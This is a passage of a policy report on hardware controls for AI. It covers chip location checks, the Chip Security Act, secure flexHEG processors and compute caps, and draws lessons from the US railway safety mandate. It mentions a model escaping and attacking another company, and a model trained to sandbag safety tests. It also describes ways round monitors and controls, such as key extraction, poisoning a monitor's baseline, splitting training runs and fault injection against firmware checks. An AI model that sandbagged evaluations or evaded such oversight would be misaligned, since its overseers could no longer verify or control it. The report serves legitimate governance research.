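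The largest claimed benefits depended on a more advanced system than the one the railways installed. GAO did not expect an overlay on existing signals to bring business benefits by itself. One freight railway told the auditors that its software already saved 4% to 6% of its fuel, and that linking it to positive train control might save another 1% to 2%, whereas Roskind had assumed 5%. By 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service, no American railway was installing the more advanced version that could increase capacity, in part because of its cost and the deadline. The railways could still add such features later at extra cost, and some expected gains over the following two decades.

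### Should Congress have done the sum first?

*Preventing a Regulatory Train Wreck* (Ellig and Horney 2016), a working paper from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, examined what Congress knew when it voted. Six hearings between 2005 and 2007 touched on the system's costs or benefits. Only one witness from the regulator mentioned the 2004 study, and only one witness, a railway chief executive, estimated the cost, at $5 billion to $8 billion. Nobody estimated how many deaths the system would prevent or compared it with other ways of reducing human error. Yet one committee reported that accidents caused by human error had already fallen by 91% since 1978, and credited better training.

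Their charge that Congress did no analysis seems fair, though the Senate committee had most of the figures it needed. Its report put the cost at $6 billion to $8 billion and said the system could prevent accidents that killed seven people and injured 55 each year. At Roskind's average of $16.8 million per death, which includes injuries and damage, seven deaths a year cost about $118 million. At that rate, a $6 billion system would take about 51 years to pay for itself, even with no maintenance costs and no discounting. The committee did not make this comparison. Its death toll was also higher than the regulator's later estimate implied, so the case against the mandate did not depend on a low death count.

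The accident investigators based their case on past crashes. Insurance Journal's *Administration Says Railroads Have Met Safety Technology Deadline* (2020) reports the safety board's view that the technology could have prevented numerous fatal accidents. In 2005 one of the board's directors counted 38 preventable accidents that the board had investigated in six years. On this view, a regulator that knows the cause of a recurring disaster and has a remedy should act before it happens again. An advocate for the victims could add that passengers cannot check whether the driver has seen a signal. Congress was entitled to spend more on preventing such deaths than a cost-benefit analysis would justify.

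These arguments show that the system would save lives, which Ellig and Horney do not deny, but not that it was the best use of the money. About 284 people a year were dying at level crossings, and preventing 2% of those deaths would have saved more lives than Roskind expected from positive train control. The Congressional Research Service similarly suggested that sensors at crossings, connected to the same braking system, might do more for safety than preventing train collisions. The act included grants for safer crossings, along with training standards and more than a dozen other measures, but Congress had not worked out which measures would save the most lives for the money.

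### Late, and over the estimate

Congress set the deadline for installing the equipment before suppliers had finished designing it. The system needed more than 20 major components, and those on one railway had to work with trains from another. By the end of 2012 the industry had spent $2.8 billion, installed about a third of the trackside units and fully equipped fewer than 1% of the locomotives that needed upgrades. Commuter railways had trouble obtaining radio frequencies, and many had to wait for the freight companies whose tracks they used. The regulator was short of staff to certify the systems. GAO warned that rushing to meet the deadline could produce an unreliable system, and advised Congress to allow extensions case by case.

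According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, Congress extended the deadline, then two months away, to the end of 2018 in an act of 29 October 2015, and allowed up to two more years for railways that met six conditions. On 29 December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 required route miles. Luczak's *100% PTC* lists the 41 railways involved, 28 of them commuter lines.

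The estimated cost of installation rose as the work went on. Roskind expected about $5.5 billion, with a high estimate of $9.4 billion. In 2013 the trade associations put the total at $10 billion or more, and by 2018 the regulator put it at about $14 billion, about 50% more than Roskind's high estimate. Some of the increase reflects inflation, and the 2018 figure is a forecast made before the work was complete. Taxpayers had provided about $2 billion in grants and loans by 2018, mostly for commuter lines. The lifetime cost is harder to judge, because Roskind assumed that yearly maintenance would equal 15% of the purchase price.

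The system has been in full operation for nearly six years, which is too short a time to judge it by the disasters it was meant to stop, since those used to happen about once every eight years. Smaller accidents are frequent enough to allow a quicker test. If about 50 preventable accidents happened each year, the middle of the range in the Senate report, a system that stopped 80% of them would cut the number to ten. Comparing the years before and after installation could reveal a drop of that size, though it would have to separate the system's effect from that of better training and other improvements.

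### What carries over to AI

The railway case is most useful to AI policy as a warning about deadlines. Congress allowed seven years for a technology that railways had been testing since the 1980s, and the work took twelve. Firms could likewise miss a legal deadline for chip hardware that nobody has yet made in quantity. If the deadline is tight, they may also choose the simplest device that complies over one with wider uses, as the railways did.

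The estimate of effectiveness is harder to transfer to AI. Roskind's 80% was an assumption, and in 2004 the regulator had simply told its contractor to design one system that was 85% effective and another that was 98% effective. Such figures were at least plausible for railways because a distracted driver is not trying to defeat the brakes, whereas the owner of an AI chip may have the motive and the money to disable a lock.

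The largest difference from the railway case is that analysts of AI hardware have no comparable accident record. Roskind could count collisions, price them and estimate what share the system would have stopped, and his critics had to work from the same record. The $60 million device in the earlier example is worth its cost if it cuts the yearly chance of disaster by one percentage point, but if it cuts the chance by 0.03 points, its costs are 20 times its benefits, as on the railways. Analysts of AI hardware can't settle a disagreement that wide by checking accident reports, whereas on the railways it would have meant that somebody had misread them.

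## Location checks on exported AI chips

Location checks are meant to catch smuggling. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have moved large numbers of them there through third countries. With location checks, officials could identify which exported chips were missing and look for them. Any effect on AI safety is indirect, because a location check does not show what a chip is computing.

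### The scale of smuggling

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual smuggling route, drawing on Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. A shell company or distributor imports the chips into Malaysia or another country where the sale is legal, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

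The structure of the trade makes this easier. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner (2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that American companies design most of the chips but have them made abroad, where American police can't easily reach them. A chip may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

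Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The research institute Epoch AI estimates between 290,000 and 1.6 million by the end of 2025, according to *Chip Smuggling* (2026), from the personal blog A Plebe's Site. Epoch counts in units of Nvidia's H100, so a chip twice as powerful counts as two. Epoch believes smuggled chips supply about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it, according to *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, from Tom's Hardware.

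The range is wide because researchers have to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which together set a minimum for the total. If those schemes involved 100,000 chips, the total would be 200,000 with half of all smuggling still hidden, or a million with 90% hidden. Feldgoise uses the same two percentages to show how much the estimate depends on this guess.

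Trade records show far less. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a report from the American non-profit C4ADS, traced restricted chips through Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company ownership. Tom's Hardware reports that the 2022 to 2025 trade data showed only $13.4 million of chips passing through countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia, but the researchers could count a shipment only if the paperwork named the chip. Criminal cases involve much larger sums. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, said in October that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity, a claim that is hard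 to accept if the charges are true.

### How a ping reveals a chip's location

The leading technique is ping-based location verification. It uses a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, and works as follows:

1. The server sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The server checks the signature, which confirms the identity of the chip that replied.
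4. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the signature, and works out how far away the chip could be.

If the round trip takes t seconds and the signal travels at v kilometres a second, the distance d must satisfy:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If a server sends a signal to a chip and gets a reply within 20 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 4,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 2,000 km of the server.

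This is an upper limit because cables rarely run straight, and both network equipment and the signing itself add delays. A chip 300 km away might easily take 20 milliseconds to answer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one could come from a distant chip or a congested network.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia and the server is in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server, which rules out China. A reply after 20 milliseconds puts it within 2,000 km, which just reaches the southern tip of the Chinese island of Hainan. A server in Hanoi, only about 140 km from the Chinese border, would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China.

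A regulator might also want to assume a higher signal speed. Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a smuggler could use one to make a chip look closer than it is. At that speed, a 20-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km.

Satellite positioning is more precise, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favours timing a chip's replies to a server because this is harder to fake. A smuggler can broadcast a false satellite signal, but since no reply can travel faster than light, a chip cannot appear closer to the server than it is.

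The weak point is the secret key, because an attacker with physical access could extract it and have a different machine near the server answer while the chip runs in China. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but real use would require distinguishing hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips.

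### Chips in storage and chips for rent

A chip can respond to a ping only if it is switched on and connected. A chip stored in a warehouse or kept offline by a smuggler won't respond. A missing response may still be a useful clue, but there would be many false alarms. If a million exported chips were subject to checks and 1% were offline for innocent reasons, officials would have 10,000 unresponsive chips to explain.

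The check also misses remote use. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia whose chips are all in their approved location. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a similar objection, that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American firm's local customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Other rules have to cover remote use. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters explainer, reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department announced limits on shipments to Southeast Asian countries where Chinese firms rent computing power.

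On-site audits and company declarations have different weaknesses:

| | Ping | On-site audit | Company declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips in storage** | Missed, though silence may raise suspicion | Found, if inspectors see the whole site | Counted, if the company is honest |
| **Chips rented remotely** | Missed | Missed, unless inspectors also examine customer records | Missed, unless the company must name its customers |
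| **How often officials can check** | As often as they like | Only as often as they can afford visits | As often as the rules require |
| **Main way to cheat** | Extract the key | Move chips in or out around the visit | Lie |

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill refers only to "periodic" audits. A site that knows when inspectors are coming can bring in borrowed chips or hide incriminating ones, so she wants audits to happen at random or at very short notice.

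### The terms of the Chip Security Act

The bill introduced in May 2025 would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on exported chips. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered to the House defence bill in June, is longer and more cautious. It covers chips for AI data centres, and computers containing them, that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It excludes ordinary central processors, network switches and all chips inside the United States.

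Commerce could choose from several mechanisms:

- regular on-site audits or inventories;
- declarations by an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips, its subsidiary, or another firm that Commerce considers reliable;
- pings from a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The requirements could differ by region and by company. If Commerce accepted audits or declarations, a firm could comply without adding any equipment. The Act would be an equipment mandate in the strict sense only where Commerce required pings or something similar.

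Commerce would have 210 days after enactment to report to Congress on the available mechanisms and their costs, 270 days to propose a rule and one year to finalize it. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, those deadlines would fall in late July, late September and December 2027. The first rule could require only techniques that were feasible and appropriate on the day of enactment. Firms would not have to invent technology on a deadline, as the railways had to, but they would have a reason to argue that pings were not yet feasible at enactment.

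Commerce would also study stronger mechanisms to prevent tampering and unauthorised use, first within two years of enactment and then annually for three more years. In each study, it would have to consider the effect on chip performance, the risk of new security flaws and the cost of defeating the mechanism at scale. Commerce could choose to require an improved mechanism within two years of finishing a study, so the first might not arrive until about four years after enactment. According to Rehman, the 2025 bill set a one-year deadline for the study and made the improvements compulsory. Rehman suspects that industry pressure caused the change.

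Sponsors also specified in the June text that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a lock that stops a chip working outside a permitted area) or any other mechanism that may hinder a chip's operation. Nor does the Act direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. These clauses do not remove any power Commerce already has under export law. A chip that turned up in China would keep working unless officials found another way to recover or disable it.

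Two other provisions could weaken the Act. Commerce could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. It would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. Commerce could also choose whether to make firms report chips whose location they could not confirm. The March committee version, which Rehman quotes, made these reports compulsory, but under the June text the final rule "may include" them. In December, the Reuters explainer still described reporting as a duty.

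### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). A bill approved in committee may never get a floor vote, so supporters tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

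By 11 November, the Senate version of the defense bill included the Chip Security Act and two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that day that the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

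Pressure on Congress grew that month after reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed over suspected smuggling to China. The company says it complies with export laws, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December. Eastland reported that negotiators had made only minimal changes to the three bills. As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law because the defence bill still needed a vote in Congress and the president's signature. Even a late agreement could have failed, since a year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had led a successful campaign to remove a different chip measure from that year's defence bill.

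### What the checks would cost and catch

In September 2026, CSET published the most detailed comparison of methods, *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It covers five approaches: physical inspections, inspections of chips sent in by post, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. It divides geolocation into satellite positioning, pings, and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

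The researchers judged whether each method was accurate, secure against cheating and repeatable, and whether officials could verify its results. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two remaining methods, physical inspections and pings, estimating what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is plausible because every inspection requires another visit, while one landmark server can check thousands of chips repeatedly. At an illustrative $10,000 a visit, monthly inspections of 500 data centres would cost $60 million a year.

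The ranking of the two methods holds across the conditions the researchers modelled, but it does not show that either is worth its cost. That depends on how much smuggling the checks would prevent. Feldgoise expects pings to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but he considers the amount of smuggling they would deter unknowable. He also acknowledges that pings have serious limitations.

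CSET recommends that Commerce initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, and follow up with physical inspections when a ping raises suspicion. The Chip Security Act may be more lenient. The June text allows company declarations, and Eastland describes a requirement that inventory monitoring could satisfy. CSET, however, found inventory software insufficiently secure. Trusting declarations makes some sense for a large American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad, since it has much to lose from a false one, but would be harder to justify for a little-known reseller.

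IAPS estimates that a software-only ping system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, to Russia. At that price, about $37,500 a chip, $1 million would buy about 27 chips.

But that budget could not cover everything a national mandate would require. Spread over five years, $1 million is $200,000 a year, roughly the full cost of one experienced investigator. Somebody would also have to pay for following up alerts, visiting suspect sites, protecting the keys against extraction and helping thousands of customers install the software. IAPS also recommends a central register of chips, since a measured location is useful only if officials know where the chip should be. Lost foreign sales, if there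 were any, could exceed all of these costs.

### Can chipmakers do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical questions privately with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). Foster said that they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

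Both sides have a stake in the bill, since Foster wants it to pass and the association's members would have to comply with it. Nvidia's own products are better evidence than either side's claims. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. TechInformed, citing Reuters, described a program that customers install themselves, which estimates a chip's location partly from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Google already tracks the chips in its own data centres, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

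On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department could audit the identity and location of their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia would also check customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia had not disclosed how it would enforce the requirement or what penalties customers would face.

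Chipmakers can now probably estimate which country a cooperative customer's chips are in. The association could still be right that they cannot do this for uncooperative customers. A smuggler has no reason to install tracking software honestly, and nobody has shown that a ping system can withstand determined tampering across hundreds of thousands of chips. Engineers may also need to address security objections, since China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in its products.

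The one-year deadline looks achievable for a basic system. Avellar's IAPS report, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes several methods that could be ready in about a year. The chip industry is much further along here than the railways were in 2008, because many of the necessary parts are already inside the chips. A system strong enough to defeat a well-funded smuggler could take much longer.

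### The indirect effect on AI safety

The bill's supporters mainly cite trade and national security. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, says the bill would protect American industry and limit adversaries' access to computing power. Even the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns on AI safety, argues that location checks would let American companies export more chips while officials concentrate on smugglers.

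Reducing chip smuggling could plausibly also make AI safer. If Chinese developers had less computing power, American developers might feel less pressure to rush, though they would still be competing with one another. Rehman suggests that records of chip locations could later help governments verify a treaty on AI. Both benefits depend on decisions that the Chip Security Act does not require.

The Act would do little about a dangerous model on a legally owned chip. The chips running the model whose escape prompted the AI Kill Switch Act could have passed every location check, because the model could attack another company without anyone moving them. The June text also exempts chips inside the United States, where American developers train many of the most capable models.

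## Chips that can verify or refuse a workload

Some proposed devices go further than location checks and would let a chip prove what kind of work it has done or refuse work that breaks a rule. Some of the parts are already on sale, but no complete version is known.

Most proposals start with the amount of computation used to train a model, which is a rough guide to its abilities and easier to measure than the abilities themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that AI chips perform.

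### The parts of a flexHEG

The most fully described device is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a secure processor and enclosure that would let a chip prove or enforce compliance with updatable rules. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a three-part study of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains its purpose, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes its engineering.

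The secure processor, or guarantee processor, is a small computer beside the AI chip. In the strongest design, it sits on the only path into and out of the chip, where it can read all incoming data and instructions and encrypt whatever leaves. It is far too slow to repeat all of the chip's work, but it could recompute a random sample and compare the answers. Petrie and Aarne would like it to keep pace with one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If an owner falsified 1,000 operations and the processor had a 1 in 192 chance of checking each one, it would have about a 0.5% chance of missing them all. The design would be public so that rival firms and governments could search it for back doors.

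The enclosure protects both the chip and the processor. A tamper-evident enclosure lets inspectors see that someone has opened it. In a tamper-responsive one, cutting a conductive mesh in the wall changes the mesh's electrical resistance, and a sensor immediately erases the secret keys. The enclosure could also destroy the chip with a surge of voltage. Heat complicates both designs, because a Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, which air or liquid has to carry through the wall. Repairs are also harder, because nobody could replace a failed chip without breaking the seal, and a sealed rack of 72 chips would lose three or four a year at an illustrative failure rate of 5%.

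The rules are software, and the processor installs a new version only if enough parties on a fixed list sign it. If the list had seven governments and five had to sign, no single government could tighten or lift a rule. An owner might ignore an unwelcome update, so the processor would also need a new licence every few months, and each licence would work only with a specified version of the rules or a later one. If licences last three months, a new rule could take that long to reach every chip.

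The last part is the proof, a short statement signed by the processor, such as "this model's training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations". Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The outside party does not see the model, its data or the exact number of operations. This is a form of attestation, in which a device cryptographically proves its identity or what software it is running.

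### A cap on training, from the agreement to the chip

Suppose several governments agree that no training run may exceed 10²⁶ operations without their approval. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach that cap in about 145 days. Under a scheme that Petrie and Aarne sketch, the rule would work roughly as follows:

1. The governments sign an update containing the cap, and each guarantee processor checks the signatures before installing it.
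2. At the start of the run, every chip restarts with an empty memory, and its processor sets a counter to zero.
3. Each processor counts the operations its own chip performs. When the chip sends data to another, the processor attaches a log of every chip whose work contributed to that data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. For a chip already on the log, it keeps the higher count.
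5. If the total stays under the cap, the processors sign a certificate for the finished model. If it reaches the cap, they block further work until the developer obtains approval.

The separate counts prevent double counting. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, a simple running total on the first chip would be 5,000 instead of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would be only about 30 megabytes.

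A developer could evade the cap by stopping just short of it, exporting the half-trained model and feeding it into a "new" run as ordinary data. To prevent this, the processors would hold large amounts of incoming data for, say, three months, unless an auditor had vouched for it. Reaching 10²⁷ operations would then take ten consecutive runs and more than two years of waiting. An honest developer with fresh training data would also have to choose between an audit and a delay.

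Rules about how a model is trained are harder to check than rules about the size of the training run. The processors would need a record of each step, which Petrie and Aarne estimate at about 10 kilobytes a second per chip. For a million chips, that is 10 gigabytes a second, more than a storage drive can write, so each processor could keep only a summary.

### Software, firmware, retrofit or redesign

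Governments could get some of these functions sooner by accepting weaker protection. The lead times below are Petrie and Aarne's estimates, and those for firmware and retrofits assume the new parts fit easily into existing systems.

| | Assurance | Lead time | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software** | Proves which software ran, but cannot stop an owner from running something else | Shortest | Underlying security features on sale |
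| **Firmware** | Can refuse to run without a licence; a skilled attacker with physical access may defeat it | 2 to 4 years | Components on sale, full system only proposed |
| **Retrofitted processor and enclosure** | Can reveal tampering and watch network traffic, but is easier to detach than a built-in device | 2 to 4 years | Early prototypes of parts |
| **Redesigned chip** | Strongest protection and best access to data | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Design proposals |

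The software route relies on trusted execution environments, sealed-off areas of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell chips already have them. Cloud customers use them to keep data secret from the computer's owner. But Petrie and Aarne found in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

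Firmware is harder to replace because many chips check it for the manufacturer's signature at startup. But an attacker can sometimes make unauthorised firmware pass by disturbing the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that regulators could adapt the operation counters already inside H100 chips for domestic rules where firms cooperate, and save enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. It also warns that the guarantee processor would be a single point of failure.

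Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add the device to every leading chip design. Another 2.7 to 3.9 years would pass before chips without it were too old for frontier training, an estimate based on Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's past generations. If manufacturers began on 1 January 2027, chips without the device would reach that point between about September 2030 and November 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the current boom in data-centre construction, but that now looks unachievable for anything that needs new hardware.

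### What engineers have measured

Performance overhead is the share of computing speed or capacity lost to a safety mechanism. No measurement of it is known for a complete flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne mention an early prototype that monitors power use but do not report its overhead.

Encryption would probably be one of the heavier tasks for such a chip. Encrypting a byte takes about 75 operations, and an H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. Encrypting the chip's connection to the wider network, at 128 gigabytes a second, would therefore use an estimated 0.5% of its capacity. Encrypting the faster links between neighbouring chips would use about 3%, and encrypting traffic to the chip's own memory about 11%. Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce this overhead.

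A chip with one fixed rule could have much lower overhead. *DataGuard* (2026) describes changes that would force an AI chip to add random noise during training, so that the finished model reveals little about any individual in the data. The calculated increase is 0.01% to 0.05% in chip area and 0.07% to 0.1% in power. These figures come from modelling, not from a manufactured chip. Unlike a flexHEG, the device cannot switch to another rule.

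The best measurements are of a simpler instrument that monitors a chip from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil to record 23.4 hours of the electric current feeding a chip while it was idle, training a model or answering requests. A statistical model learned the current patterns of idling and answering requests, and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated training with permitted requests, the monitor caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

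The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, sensors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. A more serious weakness is that an operator can secretly train a model during the initial recording, so that the monitor treats training as normal and may later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. A coil outside the chip should not slow the chip down, but it also cannot stop a forbidden job.

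Other researchers are trying to avoid relying on a processor that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data entering and leaving a cluster as raw evidence for later checks. It does not address chips the owner never declared. Mathematical proofs could in principle show that a computation was correct whatever hardware performed it. But the tests in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cover only answering requests, light fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and small-scale training, all far smaller than training a frontier model.

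### Licences that a chip must renew

Licensing a chip is a simpler way to control it than continuously checking its work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a regulator issues a cryptographic key that expires after a set amount of computation. The chip then needs a new key to continue. The owner can deliver the key by any route, so the chip does not need an internet connection. A smuggled chip would run only until its last licence expired.

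On its own, a licence limits each chip but not the size of a training run. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 7.8 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so roughly 13,000 such chips with ordinary 90-day licences could together reach the 10²⁶ cap without breaking any licence's terms. A regulator could close this gap by renewing licences only after seeing proof of what the chips had done.

In 2025, Representative Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and prevent them from starting up without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act covers only the tracking. Infobae reports that he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. Whoever issued the licences would gain the power to shut down other people's computers. Infobae does not say how long a licence would last or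 whether the requirement would apply to chips already in use.

### What a proof adds to a declaration

Without hardware checks, a regulator depends largely on what developers declare. A developer with its own data centre could declare that it uses 20% of its chips for training and 80% to answer customers' requests, while using all of them for one enormous training run. An inspector with full access might discover this, but would also see the developer's trade secrets. A flexHEG could prove to the regulator whether the declaration is true while keeping other information private.

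Moderately secure chips may be enough for domestic rules. A company would find it hard to hide an attack on thousands of chips from its employees, and a government can prosecute the company if one of them reports it. International agreements need stronger protection, because a state might organise the attack itself and no court could punish it. Verification by the chips is also more useful for these agreements, since rival states rarely trust the same inspector.

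Petrie and colleagues tested this with a simple model of two states deciding whether to keep an agreement. The agreement held if early detection limited a cheating state's chance of winning the AI race to 75%, an uncontrolled race carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and winning was worth less than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. If defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, cheating at those thresholds is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, against 1 for keeping the agreement. Reliable chips can speed up detection, but they cannot change how a government values victory. With the same 75% chance of winning, a government that put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and valued victory at twice the status quo would get 1.43 by cheating and so would break the agreement.

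### Tampering, old chips and the limits of counting

Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. They found only four devices on sale with the highest American rating for physical security, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken these four, but their security against a state is unknown, and attackers have broken an older IBM device.

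An agreement depends on how much it costs to defeat each device. Opening 10,000 enclosures would cost $10 billion at $1 million a chip, which might deter even a large state, but only $10 million at $1,000 a chip. Petrie and Aarne say the true figure is hard to estimate. An attacker also might not need to open every enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised chips could secretly connect clusters that were supposed to stay separate.

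Older chips are another way to evade the rules. A chip that is no longer competitive for frontier training can still run a finished model, and a state could stockpile such chips or make new ones without the device. Gomes, who favours hardware checks over restrictions on the release of AI models, also lists legacy hardware among the problems to solve in a transition.

A chip searching software for security flaws performs the same computation whether its user means to repair the flaws or exploit them. This is the hardest limit to overcome, and it would remain even if every chip had a perfect enclosure. No cap on computation would catch a job as small as the experiment Gomes cites, in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20.

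A cap can still flag the few training runs that deserve closer human review. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could also require safety tests during training and halt a model that scores too high on dangerous abilities. But a developer could train the model to score low on those tests, and the researchers call preventing this a very difficult open problem.

### Whether a mandate should wait for a working product

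The argument over timing has already begun with location checks. Trade associations wanted proof that the technology worked at global scale before the Chip Security Act took effect. The CAIS Action Fund called this a catch-22 because the associations opposed the deployment that would provide the proof. Its argument was fairly strong for location checks, which already had working prototypes on H100 chips.

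Few customers would pay extra for a chip that can refuse to run their workloads, so chipmakers have little reason to develop one unless the law requires it. Petrie and colleagues expect companies that want to protect their models from theft to pay for some of the groundwork, such as encryption and secure enclosures. But preventing theft would not give those companies a reason to pay for a system that counts operations for a regulator.

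A deadline can produce a device when engineers know how to build it and lack only money or motivation. Licence checks in firmware may be close to that point, but an enclosure that can withstand a hostile state is not, and a deadline would probably give the government a weaker one. The railways finished five years late even though their braking systems faced no attackers.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that governments wait until a secure design exists before requiring the equipment for certain uses. However, if chipmakers did nothing until a design had passed three years of development and testing, the new chips would take over between 2033 and 2037 instead of between 2030 and 2034.

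A government could shorten the wait by paying for the design now. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working flexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million, and their estimates for the separate projects total roughly 40 to 90 person-years before integration. Congress could then pass a law that makes the duty begin a fixed time after a design survives attacks by independent experts. Chipmakers would know what was coming, but those that disliked the duty would have a reason to let the design fail. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour starting with the network card that connects a chip to the rest of the data centre, because another company could build a secure version. That company would still need the data centre's cooperation to install it.

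## Shutdown and containment equipment in data centres

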